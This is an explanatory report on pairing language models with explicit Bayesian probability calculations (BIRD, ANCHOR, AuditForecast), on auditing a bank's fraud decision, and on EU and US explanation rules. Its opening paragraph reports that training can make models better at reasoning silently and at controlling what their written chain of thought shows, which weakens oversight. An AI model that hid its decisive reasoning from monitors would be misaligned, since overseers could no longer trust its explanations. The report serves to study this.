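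The trend will probably continue. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that better base models and some architecture changes make models better at reasoning without written steps. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains.

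Weighing three reports about a card payment takes a person far less than 40 minutes, so a model like GPT-6 Astra may be able to do it without writing anything down. Its explanation could then be fluent and consistent with the decision but leave out the step that determined it. None of this shows that a particular explanation is false.

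## Language models that feed an explicit probability model

A developer who can't rely on a language model's account of its own reasoning can move the calculation outside the model. The language model still searches for documents, interprets them and suggests which considerations matter. It then passes its findings to a short program, which computes the probability by a fixed rule. A reviewer can change one input, rerun the program and see how the result changes.

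In the systems below, the inputs to the calculation are more open to doubt than the calculation itself. A language model supplies the likelihood ratios, which in earlier sections came from counting past cases. Sometimes it also chooses the variables and decides which ones depend on which.

### BIRD

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, describe an early system of this kind. It handles questions with two possible outcomes, such as whether a city should build a charging station at a certain site, and works in five steps:

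1. The language model writes sentences about situations that would favour each outcome, then condenses them into factors, such as accessibility, each with a few possible values.
2. It states which outcome each value supports, and the system drops factors that make no difference.
3. A program draws 128 random combinations of values. The language model rates each one on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", which the program converts to fixed percentages.
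4. The program fits one probability to each value, so that the combined probabilities come as close as possible to those ratings.
5. For a particular site, the language model decides which values the description implies, and the program computes the result.

The rule in steps 4 and 5 starts from an even prior and multiplies each value's odds, so two values that each put an outcome at 75% (odds of 3 to 1) together give 90% (9 to 1).

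If the description doesn't specify a factor, BIRD averages over that factor's values with equal weights. An unspecified third factor with values at 75% and 25% would change the 90% to either 96% or 75%, so BIRD outputs the average, 86%. With four such factors, it outputs 78%. Averaging is correct if the factors are independent causes of the outcome. If they are independent signs of it, like the reports in the bank's table, a factor that nobody has observed should leave the 90% unchanged.

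In the main test, people compared two descriptions that favoured the same outcome and judged which gave it more support, or whether they were equal. Each system gave a probability for one description at a time. On a score that balances precision and recall, BIRD reached 0.59 with either of two Llama models. GPT-4 reached 0.29 when it reasoned in writing and stated a probability, below the 0.33 for guessing. It reached 0.54 when it saw both descriptions and only had to choose between them.

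This test measures whether the probabilities are in the right order. A system that doubled all its log-odds would get the same score, so the result does not show that outcomes BIRD rates at 90% happen 90% of the time. In picking the right outcome, BIRD beat written reasoning by about 1.5 points on each of three datasets with the newer Llama model. With the older model, it did better on one dataset and worse on two.

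### ANCHOR

Those comparisons left out descriptions that matched none of BIRD's factors. *ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that this happened in about 12% of cases. A longer list of factors would match more descriptions, but its entries would overlap, and multiplying their odds would count the same evidence twice.

ANCHOR generates a long list of factors, groups them by meaning and retrieves the few closest to each description. It then averages two probabilities, one from naive Bayes and one from a Bayesian network in which the language model has linked related factors to a shared hidden variable.

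Suppose two overlapping factors each put the outcome at 80%. Naive Bayes gives 94%. If the hidden variable is present in 80% of cases with the outcome and 20% of cases without it, the network gives 76%, and adding more factors to the group can't raise that above 80%. The equal-weight average of the two results is 85%. But the network also weakens a factor that overlaps with no others, giving 68% instead of 80%. This happens because ANCHOR prompts the language model to estimate how strongly the factor indicates the outcome, then uses that estimate for the link between the factor and the hidden variable.

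On BIRD's comparison test, ANCHOR scored 0.61 with the Qwen2.5-72B model and found a matching factor in almost every case. A version of BIRD that forced every description to match a factor scored 0.53. ANCHOR also used about a quarter as many tokens. Removing the network lowered the score by 0.09 with this model but by only 0.01 with a smaller one, so it is uncertain how much modelling the overlap helps. On four fact-checking datasets, ANCHOR's balanced accuracy was between 56% and 73%, where guessing gives 50%.

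Qiu and colleagues warn that fewer "unknown" answers may mean more confident answers based on the wrong factors. For a bank, an unmatched case is useful because it shows that the list of factors does not cover the payment.

### Networks built by language models

Language models can also draw the graph of a Bayesian network. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's o3 a description of each variable and asked for all the arrows at once. A program checked the answer for loops and contradictions and prompted o3 again if it found any. The researchers then counted the arrows they would have to add, remove or reverse to match the published graph.

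o3's graph exactly matched a textbook medical network with eight variables. For a car insurance network with 52 arrows, its graph was on average 35.6 changes away from the correct one. That is a poor match, but conventional methods with 100 cases of data and no language model were 49 to 72 changes away. When GPT-4.1 revised the graph using the same number of cases, the distance rose to 40.2. The medical network dates from 1988 and may have been in o3's training data, although Zhang and colleagues report tests that suggest reasoning rather than memory.

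Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, kept the graphs of 80 published networks and asked language models for the probabilities. GPT-4o's tables were closer to the published ones than tables that treat every value as equally likely. The guesses were more useful as a starting point for data:

p = (α × q + c) / (α + n)

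Here q is the language model's probability for a value, c is the number of observed cases with that value, n is the total number of observed cases, and α is the number of cases the model's guess counts for. If q is 20%, α is 10, and three of five observed cases have the value, the result is 5/15, or 33%. GPT-4o's guesses combined with three sampled cases came closer to the published tables than 30 cases alone. With 10,000 cases, the estimates were closer without the guesses. The formula suits an audit because α is an explicit measure of how much the guess counts.

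Some researchers replace the single guess with a panel of simulated respondents. *Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (Rahul and Chowdhury, 2026) models whether people in India intend to consult an Ayurvedic doctor about diabetes. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered as 100 invented people, such as a 48-year-old housewife from Uttar Pradesh. For each entry in the network's probability tables, a program dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers and averaged the rest. The survey took 8,601 model calls and two hours, and cost about $6.

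The researchers checked the network against 11 predictions from health psychology. Seven held, three failed and one was inconclusive. This is weak support, because Gemini was probably trained on the same theories. Rahul and Chowdhury also drew 100,000 artificial cases from the network and re-estimated its tables from them, but they acknowledge that this cannot test the network against real customers. The 100 personas also provide less information than 100 independent respondents would. If the personas' errors had the correlation of 0.72 that Bara measured between repeated readings by one model, they would provide about as much information as 1.4 independent respondents. The network nevertheless produces precise estimates, such as that changing social norms would raise the share of people with a high intention by 7.5 percentage points.

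*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports a harder test of simulated panels. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's reasons and revise their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz had language models play all the roles. To check accuracy, they asked five personas to estimate an AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark from other agents' results. The estimates of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean.

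The panels were much worse at estimating their own uncertainty. The ranges they gave contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent outperformed all the agents the panel had seen, which is the situation that matters most for forecasting new risks.

Most quantities in a risk model have no known value, so researchers compare language models' estimates with those of human experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) reports that its simulated experts agreed closely with one of two human groups on trends and reasons. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) collects estimates from both people and language models for a Bayesian network of attack scenarios. Written reasons help when the two disagree. Lorenz and Fritz traced one persistent gap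 between simulated and human estimates to an ambiguous question, and the estimates became consistent after they reworded it.

### AuditForecast

Forecasting provides the test that these networks lack, because the outcome soon becomes known. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, built AuditForecast to answer yes-or-no questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price implies a probability. A single language-model agent works through three stages:

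1. It chooses a quantitative model suited to the question, looks up the inputs that model needs and runs code to compute a base probability.
2. It searches for factors that the model leaves out. Each must pass a scope check, that the base probability does not already include it, and an independence check, that it does not share a cause with another factor. The agent merges or drops factors that fail.
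3. It gives each remaining factor an odds multiplier, which serves as a likelihood ratio, and multiplies them all with the base odds.

One question was whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on May 19, 2026. The overnight price was $296.71. A standard model of price movements, with a daily volatility of 1.53% and no upward or downward trend, gave a base probability of 23.6%. The agent then added three factors:

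| Item | Odds multiplier | Added to log-odds | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability of 23.6% | – | −1.17 | – |
| Weak stock index futures overnight | 0.85 | −0.16 | 21.3% |
| Repeated failure to stay above $300 | 0.78 | −0.25 | 22.7% |
| Good results and a share buyback | 1.12 | +0.11 | 17.0% |
| Total | 0.74 | −1.47 | 18.6% with all three |

Apple closed below $300. Three "deep research" agents, which search more widely and write longer reports, had estimated the probability at 75%, 45% and 43%.

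The layout lets a reader see that the agent probably counted the weak index futures twice. The agent took the futures from about 12:07 a.m. and Apple's price from 1:08 a.m., when the shares had already slipped from their previous close of $297.84, so the price in the base model probably reflected the weak futures already. The agent's scope check passed the futures factor because the model assumes no trend, but a reviewer could remove the factor and get 21.3%.

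Cao and colleagues ran AuditForecast with GPT-5.4 on 831 questions that were still open when it answered and closed within a week. For comparison, the same model searched and reasoned in the ordinary way. The Brier scores were:

| Source of questions | AuditForecast | Ordinary search and reasoning | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket (562 questions) | 0.1225 | 0.1342 | 0.1494 |
| Kalshi (220) | 0.0870 | 0.1028 | 0.1060 |
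| FutureX (49) | 0.0922 | 0.1274 | – |

The improvement on Polymarket was large for cryptocurrencies (from 0.160 to 0.126) but negligible for sports (from 0.254 to 0.252), where answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The number of questions also overstates the amount of evidence, because one event, such as the Iran ceasefire that drove a broad market rally, can settle many stock questions at once.

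Most of the advantage seems to come from the base probability. On 369 questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.0980, and adding the factors improved this to 0.0938. Two time-series forecasting models scored 0.124. Asking for structured output was not enough by itself. When the agent had to list weighted evidence but could combine it in any way, it almost always started from 50% and added or subtracted points. On 149 questions, this approach did worse than AuditForecast on both markets.

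The researchers also removed or replaced parts of the system, but on only 37 events:

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.0764 |
| Base probability alone | 0.0802 |
| Factors added as percentage points | 0.0807 |
| Factors weighed in prose | 0.0815 |
| No scope check | 0.0817 |
| No independence check | 0.0824 |

Only the full system beat the base probability alone, which suggests that factors make forecasts worse unless the agent screens and combines them properly. But the differences are tiny for so few events. Changing a single forecast from 20% to 50% for an event that did not happen would raise the average by 0.006, about as much as removing either check did.

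Two comparisons give more direct evidence that the independence check reduces double counting. In events where the agent had merged factors, it kept an average of 1.1 factors with the check and 2.6 without it. Two stronger language models looked for factors with a common cause and found double counting in 6% and 9% of cases with the check, and 13% without it.

### What the forecasting records revealed

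Every forecast had the same parts, so Cao and colleagues could compare them after the events. For questions about stock prices, 92% of the forecasts used the same kind of formula, but some took the volatility from past price movements, some from option prices, and some from a blend of the two.

A language model then searched for what had happened between each stock forecast and its outcome, and assessed the agent's factors. It judged the direction correct for 73% of them and the size reasonable for 66%. When the size was wrong, the agent had overstated the factor much more often than understated it. The agent had also captured 74% of the important factors it could have known about. Some of the factors it missed were in its own search notes. In one group of stock forecasts, the agent often mentioned the Iran ceasefire in its notes but included it as a factor only about half the time.

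These percentages are rough, because the researchers told the judging model how each question had turned out. A judge told that Apple closed below $300 may favour factors that pointed downwards. Even perfect likelihood ratios would often point the wrong way, since weak evidence for an outcome frequently appears when the outcome does not happen. A figure of 73% therefore can't show whether the multipliers were accurate.

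### The objection of false precision

The agent chose the 0.78 in the Apple forecast without measuring it, and could just as easily have written 0.75 or 0.85. Exact arithmetic on such numbers makes the resulting 18.6% look like a measurement. The arithmetic would still be correct if the agent had settled on an answer first and chosen multipliers to reach it, or if a multiplier had included information from elsewhere, as the concept scores in an earlier section did.

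The objection is correct about the decimals. When Cao and colleagues ran the system five times on 50 questions, the forecasts for a typical question had a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. The three Apple factors together moved the forecast by only 5 points. When the same factor reappeared in different words, its direction was consistent in 86% of cases.

Checking a single multiplier against outcomes is also impractical. A multiplier of 1.12 raises a 50% prior to 52.8%, and reducing the margin of error to the size of that effect would take about 1,200 comparable cases.

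Invented numbers can still improve a forecast if their direction is usually right and their size is modest. The factors improved AuditForecast's scores with all three language models it used, on all three sets of questions. Similarly, when Feng and colleagues replaced BIRD's fitted probabilities with a crude 75%, 50% or 25%, its score fell only from 0.59 to 0.57. The choice of factors and the rule for combining them mattered much more than the exact values.

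An agent that weighs the evidence in prose also gives each piece some weight, but doesn't record it as a number that anyone can correct. With recorded multipliers, a bank could fit one coefficient to past outcomes and use it to weaken all the multipliers if they tend to be too strong. A coefficient of 0.5 would raise the Apple forecast from 19% to 21%. The bank should round the result and show how much it varies between runs.

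The objection is stronger when no outside data constrains the calculation. AuditForecast starts from market prices and volatilities that anyone can look up. In the Ayurveda network, a language model supplied every probability, and there were no outcomes to correct them against.

### Safety proposals that rely on explicit models

Several proposals for making advanced AI safer rely on a similar division of work. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the software directing language models should follow Bayes' rule, though the models themselves need not. This controller would keep a probability for whatever matters to the task, such as whether a piece of code will pass its tests, and update it after each message from a model or tool. It would make another query only if the expected benefit exceeded the cost.

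The bank could use such a controller to decide when to run a further check. With the earlier costs of 2 for wrongly holding a payment and 8 for wrongly releasing one, holding a payment with a 23% probability of fraud costs 1.54 on average. A check that flags 90% of fraudulent payments and 20% of genuine ones would let the bank hold only the flagged payments. The expected cost would then be

0.77 × 0.2 × 2 + 0.23 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.49

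so the check is worth running if it costs less than 1.05. If the probability of fraud were 1%, a flag would raise it only to 4%. The bank would release the payment either way, and the check would be worth nothing.

Papamarkou and colleagues offer design sketches but no experiments. They concede that there is little evidence that ordinary prompting performs worse because it lacks an explicit probability model, especially on short or low-stakes tasks. Some critics of the idea prefer methods that learn good actions by trial and error or guard against the worst case, neither of which requires anyone to specify priors and likelihoods. Problems described in earlier sections also apply to the proposal, since repeated calls to the same tool give correlated evidence and the assumed error rates may be wrong. Suggested remedies include recalibrating on outcomes, weakening the updates and passing doubtful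 cases to a person.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes building the probabilities into the AI itself, in a system called Scientist AI that would explain and predict instead of pursuing goals. Its world model would generate theories that could explain the observations. Its inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true, carrying nothing over from one question to the next. Training would aim for a single correct probability for each question, which would leave the system little freedom to slant its answers. One intended use is as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's planned action would cause serious harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

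In this design, the correct probability is the one that follows from the world model, which may itself be wrong, and a trained network would only approximate that probability. A guardrail also needs to be accurate at very low probabilities. Confirming with 95% confidence that a certain kind of action causes harm less than once in 10,000 times would require observing about 30,000 such actions without any harm.

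Papamarkou and colleagues think that fully Bayesian language models, which keep a probability distribution over their own parameters, are infeasible for realistic systems. Their doubt applies only partly to Scientist AI, because it would keep a distribution over theories instead.

Guaranteed safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, combines a world model that describes how an AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification or bounds the probability that it does not. People could then inspect a written model and a proof instead of a neural network. But the proof holds only within the world model, so it does not cover routes to harm that the model leaves out.

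That limitation is serious for general-purpose AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, explains that risk models work well for nuclear plants and aircraft because engineers can specify how these systems fail. Advanced AI systems have many uses in open-ended settings, and current methods cannot represent all the variables and interactions involved. Jackson and colleagues consider Bayesian networks a good way to make causal assumptions explicit and update them with new evidence. They list validating the models and tracking their assumptions among the open problems.

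## What an auditor can check

An auditor who reviews the bank's decision months later must be able to repeat the calculation and question its numbers, which requires more than the table of weights.

### The record

For the card payment, the bank could store one entry for each source. The supplier's score comes from the bank's own transaction model, and the last column shows how to record that shared origin.

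| | Transaction model | Customer's message | Device record | Supplier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and provenance | Payment 7731, card ledger, 14:02 | Email 5120, received 13:04 | Device log entry 889, 14:02 | Supplier's reply, 14:02, derived from the transaction model |
| Reader and version | Classifier 4.2 | Language model and prompt 1.8 | Matching rule 2.0 | None |
| Report | High score | Asks about a text requesting a security code | Phone in use for two years | High score |
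| Seen in fraudulent cases | 600 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | – |
| Seen in genuine cases | 150 of 5,000 | 500 of 5,000 | 4,000 of 5,000 | – |
| Likelihood ratio | 20 | 3 | 0.5 | 1, given the transaction model |
| Dependence group | A | B | C | A |
| Added to log-odds | +3.00 | +1.10 | −0.69 | 0 |

A second part covers the decision as a whole:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses | Fraudulent or genuine |
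| Prior | 1%, from 1,000 frauds among 100,000 flagged payments last quarter |
| Combination rule | Sum of weights, version 3, with groups A, B and C assumed conditionally independent |
| Result | Log-odds of −1.19, or 23% |
| Threshold | Hold above 20% |
| Action | Held at 14:03 |
| Human override | Released at 14:40 by investigator 12, after the customer confirmed the payment by phone |
| Retrieved but not entered | Email 5098 |

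The counts matter because a ratio of 20 based on 6,000 cases deserves more trust than the same ratio based on 60. The times show what the bank knew when it acted. The bank should also keep a copy of each input and each reader's output, because a device log can change and a supplier can retire a language model. An engineering guide, aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, recommends giving every dataset and training run its own identifier so an engineer can trace a faulty output to the data behind the model.

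The record of the override must include the investigator's reason as well as their name. The phone call gave the investigator new evidence, and without a note of it, it would look like the investigator made the release because they disagreed with the calculation.

### Recomputing the result

The auditor first repeats the sum: −4.60 + 3.00 + 1.10 − 0.69 + 0 = −1.19. This catches arithmetic mistakes, an outdated rule and entries that someone altered later. The auditor can then recalculate the ratios from the counts and rerun the readers on the stored inputs. A language model may give a different output each time, so the auditor needs many reruns to measure how often the decision changes.

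The check is most valuable when a language model did the arithmetic. In *An exploratory study of hybrid explanation of Bayesian network derived likelihood ratios* (2026), Keppens gave GPT-5.4 complete Bayesian networks for criminal cases and asked it 100 times per case to calculate and explain a likelihood ratio. In one case, investigators found traces of the victim on the suspect, then traces of the suspect on the victim. Given the first finding, the second has a likelihood ratio of about 18. In nearly half the runs, GPT-5.4 ignored the first finding and gave about 390. A typical explanation in these runs included an incorrect argument that the first finding made no difference. In another case, 4 of the 100 runs gave 1.21 instead of 0.66, which turned evidence for the defence into evidence for the prosecution.

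When a program supplied the exact ratio and the prompt told GPT-5.4 not to recalculate it, every run gave the right figure. The model only had to copy the number, so this was an easy test, but the result supports keeping the arithmetic outside the language model.

Recomputing the sum cannot reveal a wrong input. It also cannot show that the sum determined what the bank did, since an employee could decide first and fill in the record afterwards. The auditor can look for this by comparing the results with the bank's actions across all payments. Any payment that the bank released with a result above 20%, or held with a result below it, should have an override with a reason.

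### Removing or altering a source

To see how much a source mattered, the auditor deletes its entry and recomputes. van Leeuwen, Verbrugge and colleagues, in *Building a Stronger Case*, provide an example from a Dutch murder investigation. A witness first told the police that the suspect, Francis, had been at the barn where the victim was shot, and later said he had seen nobody else there. Their Bayesian network gives these probabilities, with all the other evidence entered:

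| Testimony entered | Francis guilty of murder | Francis guilty of complicity |
|---|---|---|
| First statement only | 88% | 12% |
| Second statement only | 2% | 98% |
| Both | 59% | 41% |

The researchers chose the probabilities themselves without consulting a legal or forensic expert, so the figures are not estimates of Francis's guilt. But an auditor can use them to see that the conclusion depends on how far a court believes one witness, which would not be clear from the 59% alone.

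An auditor can delete an entry or alter it, and the two can give different probabilities. If the customer's message is deleted, the bank's table gives a 9.2% probability of fraud, which is the figure if nobody had checked the inbox. If the entry is changed to show that the bank checked and found no message, the probability falls to 7.3%, because messages are absent in 70% of fraudulent payments and 90% of genuine ones, a ratio of 0.78. A customer who asks what would have happened if she had not written should get the 7.3% figure.

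The auditor can also alter a source and rerun the reader, for example by changing the phone's history from two years to two days, which tests the reader as well as the sum. Neither test shows whether a source deserved its influence. Some sources copy others, as the supplier's score does, so the auditor should remove whole dependence groups as well as single sources.

### Comparing probabilities with outcomes

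Once the bank knows which payments were fraudulent, the auditor can take all the payments with a stated probability near 23% and count the frauds. Out of 100 such payments, about 23 should be fraudulent, with a margin of error of 8. If high scores and messages overlap as they did for the travelling customers, the correct probability is 13%, and the count will probably be close to 13. This check can expose a false independence assumption, which recomputing the probability would miss because it uses the same assumption.

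Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If the true rate is 13% for domestic payments and 33% for payments abroad, and the two are equally common, the overall rate is still 23%. The auditor should repeat the count within groups of customers and payments, although each group will have fewer cases and a wider margin of error.

The known outcomes may also be a biased sample. If the bank holds a payment and the customer never answers the phone, nobody may learn whether it was fraudulent. The problem is worse for loans because a lender cannot observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The most direct remedy, which costs money, is for the lender to approve a small random sample of the applications it would normally refuse. An auditor also cannot use a calibration check to establish that a particular decision was right.

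### Looking for evidence that never entered the sum

The earlier checks start from what is in the calculation. To find omissions, the auditor compares its entries with everything the system retrieved. Cao and colleagues did this and found that AuditForecast had left out factors mentioned in its own search notes.

In the bank's record, the auditor should examine email 5098, which was left out of the sum. Suppose the customer wrote in it that she would be abroad that week. If such notices accompany 5% of fraudulent flagged payments and 15% of genuine ones, independently of the other reports, the email has a likelihood ratio of one third. Including it lowers the probability of fraud from 23% to 9%, and the bank would have released the payment. The auditor could not have found this omission by checking the sum alone.

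This comparison requires a log of searches and retrieved documents, including those that no reader used. Even with the log, the comparison misses evidence that nobody searched for. An auditor who already knows the outcome may also overestimate how relevant an omitted document seemed at the time, so it is better to have someone who does not know the outcome judge the omissions.

### What an exact sum leaves open

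The transaction model's +3.00 may be an accurate average and still be wrong for this payment. Suppose that 120 of the 600 fraudulent payments with high scores were made abroad, as were 75 of the 150 genuine ones. A high score on a payment abroad then has a ratio of (120/1,000) / (75/5,000) = 8, and a high score on a payment at home has a ratio of 32. If this payment was made abroad, the probability of fraud is 11% instead of 23%. The auditor could find this by splitting the cases by location, but would first have to suspect that location mattered, which can't be seen from the classifier's score.

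The list of hypotheses also affects the result before anyone adds a weight. A criminal might trick a customer into making the payment herself, from her usual phone. If the bank's past cases label such payments as genuine because the customer approved them, the familiar phone will count against fraud and the system will tend to release them, even though every ratio would match the counts. In the Dutch case, a record with murder as its only hypothesis would show 2% after the second statement but would omit the 98% for complicity.

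Someone also has to decide which sources to consult. If a bank never asks whether the customer is travelling, its record of the calculation can be complete even though the calculation lacks this information. An auditor should therefore ask who chose the hypotheses and sources, what they rejected and why.

### Reporting in medicine and forensic science

Doctors often ignore clinical prediction models, even accurate ones. *Clinical evidence framework for Bayesian networks* (Yet, Perkins and colleagues, 2017) cites evidence that one reason is doubt about the basis of the models. Often only the developers know which research a model rests on. The paper's framework presents the supporting research alongside the network, together with conflicting studies and evidence about relevant factors that the developers left out. Users can also query the framework to find gaps. The paper's example is a network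 for coagulopathy, the clotting failure that Kyrimi and colleagues' network also predicts.

The same arrangement would suit the bank. Alongside the device record, it could keep the study that the ratio of 0.5 is based on, any later study that found a different ratio, and the reasons for leaving out the customer's location. An auditor could then challenge these choices, provided that developers record the evidence against their own model.

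Forensic scientists already report evidence in a form close to the bank's table. In guidelines published in 2015, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes tells them to state the value of a finding as a likelihood ratio. The prior, which depends on the rest of the case, is outside the scientist's expertise.

The ratio has to apply to what the laboratory reported, which may differ from what is true. Taroni, Garbolino and Bozza, in *A probabilistic graphical model for assessing equivocal evidence*, use separate nodes for the hypothesis, the evidence and the expert's report of it. The probability of a report is then

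P(report | H) = P(feature | H) × s + [1 − P(feature | H)] × f

where s is the chance that the laboratory reports a feature that is present, and f is the chance that it reports one that is absent. The same formula applies to not-H. Suppose that a DNA profile is certain to match if the suspect left the stain, and that one other person in a million would match. With a perfect laboratory, the ratio is a million. If the laboratory wrongly declares a match once in 1,000 comparisons, the ratio falls to about 1,000, because an error is now a much likelier explanation than a coincidence.

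The bank's ratios already reflect its readers' mistakes because they are calculated from counts of what the readers reported. A ratio calculated from published figures on how common a feature is would not reflect those mistakes, so the record should show which kind of ratio it contains.

Taroni and colleagues also cover experts who are unsure of their own observations. Suppose an investigator, after weighing all the evidence, is only 70% sure that a payment came from the customer's usual phone. The bank calculates that the probability of fraud is 23% if the phone is the usual one and 65% if it isn't. The weighted average is 0.7 × 23% + 0.3 × 65% ≈ 36%. If the bank had treated the phone as certainly familiar, it would have understated the risk.

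Courts also have to avoid mistaking the ratio for the odds of guilt. A ratio of 18 means that the evidence is 18 times as probable if the suspect is guilty than if the suspect is innocent, not that guilt is 18 times as probable as innocence. The bank's three reports have a combined ratio of 30, and someone who took this for the odds of fraud would put the probability of fraud at 97% when it is 23%. When Keppens tried to lead GPT-5.4 into this mistake, it usually interpreted the ratio correctly.

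GPT-5.4 explained counterintuitive evidence better when Keppens gave it more of the calculation. In the case with the ratio of 0.66, a jury acquits a defendant and then learns of his past offences, which slightly favour innocence. With only the exact ratio and probabilities, GPT-5.4 gave a valid but shallow explanation. When Keppens added figures for how each variable influenced its neighbours, it often identified the reason, which is that there is little hard evidence against an innocent defendant, so his past offences become a likelier explanation of why the police charged him. Keppens assessed these explanations himself and did not test whether jurors or investigators understood them.

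### How well people use the displays

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed the ten machine learning practitioners for an average of 1.7 hours each while they used the weight-of-evidence tool. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, the participants answered questions about a model that sorted news articles into six categories using 59 features.

Seven of the ten participants had difficulty with priors. On average, participants spent a third of the tutorial on them, and most ended up ignoring or misusing them. Two gave wrong answers in the main study because they confused a negative weight with a negative value of the feature. In the bank's table, the equivalent mistake would be to read the −0.69 as a fact about the phone instead of as evidence against fraud. Seven of the ten correctly answered questions about why the model had ruled out particular categories, using explanations that eliminated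 the alternatives in stages. Those who spent longer on the tutorial tended to do better.

The study had few participants and no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the tool helped. Participants also had to explain the model's predictions, whereas an auditor has the harder task of noticing when a prediction is wrong.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) tested that task directly in a series of preregistered, randomised experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The researchers varied the number of features and whether participants could see how the model calculated its prediction, but kept the predictions the same. Participants who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at anticipating its predictions, but did not follow its advice more closely. When the model made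 a large mistake, participants who could see its workings were worse at noticing and correcting it, apparently because they had too much information to process.

This is a serious problem for the audit record, which shows far more information than a price model with a few coefficients. The result came from members of the public using an unfamiliar tool. Trained auditors with a fixed list of checks may do better, but the bank should not assume they will.

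The bank could run its own experiment by planting errors in old records, such as a duplicated source or an outdated prior. It would randomly assign reviewers to see either the full record or only the sources and the result. If the full record raised detection from 50% to 70%, about 90 reviewers in each group would usually be enough to confirm the difference.

### Logging and explanation under the EU AI Act

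Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on the market, and help the organisation using it to monitor its operation.

As of December 2026, this duty does not yet apply. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, systems in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly from then on. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

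The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the Annex III uses, so the duty would apply to a system that assesses loan applicants. It would probably not apply to the card check, because Annex III makes an exception for detecting financial fraud.

A list of contributions alone would not satisfy Article 12, because the logs have to cover the system's operation over time, including events such as a modification or a malfunction. But the article's stated purposes do not require likelihood ratios or a decision that anyone can recompute, so a lender could comply with logs much less informative than the bank's record.

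Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on an AI system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them and, in their view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most systems listed in Annex III. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, the organisation using the system must clearly and meaningfully explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

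A list of contributions in plain language would probably cover the main elements of a decision. The lender would still have to explain what the AI did and what its staff did, so the record needs the threshold and the override. A bare table of log-odds would probably not be enough, since few applicants could understand it. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide the right to an explanation, and the data protection right that the Court of Justice interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is already in force.

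### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2024), the Fair Credit Reporting Act imposes a separate duty on anyone, including landlords, employers and insurers, who bases an adverse decision even partly on a consumer report.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars on how the first duty applies to AI. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), summarised by Mondaq, the bureau stated that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even if they use a model nobody fully understands. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it stated that lenders may not pick reasons from its sample checklist if those reasons do not accurately reflect why they refused the applicant, according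 to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023). The bureau withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025 and has archived its page for the 2023 circular. Lenders still owe applicants their reasons, because withdrawing guidance does not repeal the statute.

A list of contributions can help a lender identify the main reasons for a refusal, but an entry such as "credit model: −1.8" is too vague to serve as a reason. The applicant needs to know what in their history lowered the score, and that information is inside the credit model. The reasons a lender gives also depend on how it defines contribution. If two databases hold the same missed payment, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so each has a leave-one-out contribution of zero. A lender that ranked reasons by this measure could omit the missed payment that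 caused the refusal.

PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that after a refusal based on rental history, the borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained that history. It also reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unlawful discrimination. A contribution of −0.8 for rental history would not reveal whether that history acts as a proxy, so the lender has to compare outcomes across groups of applicants.

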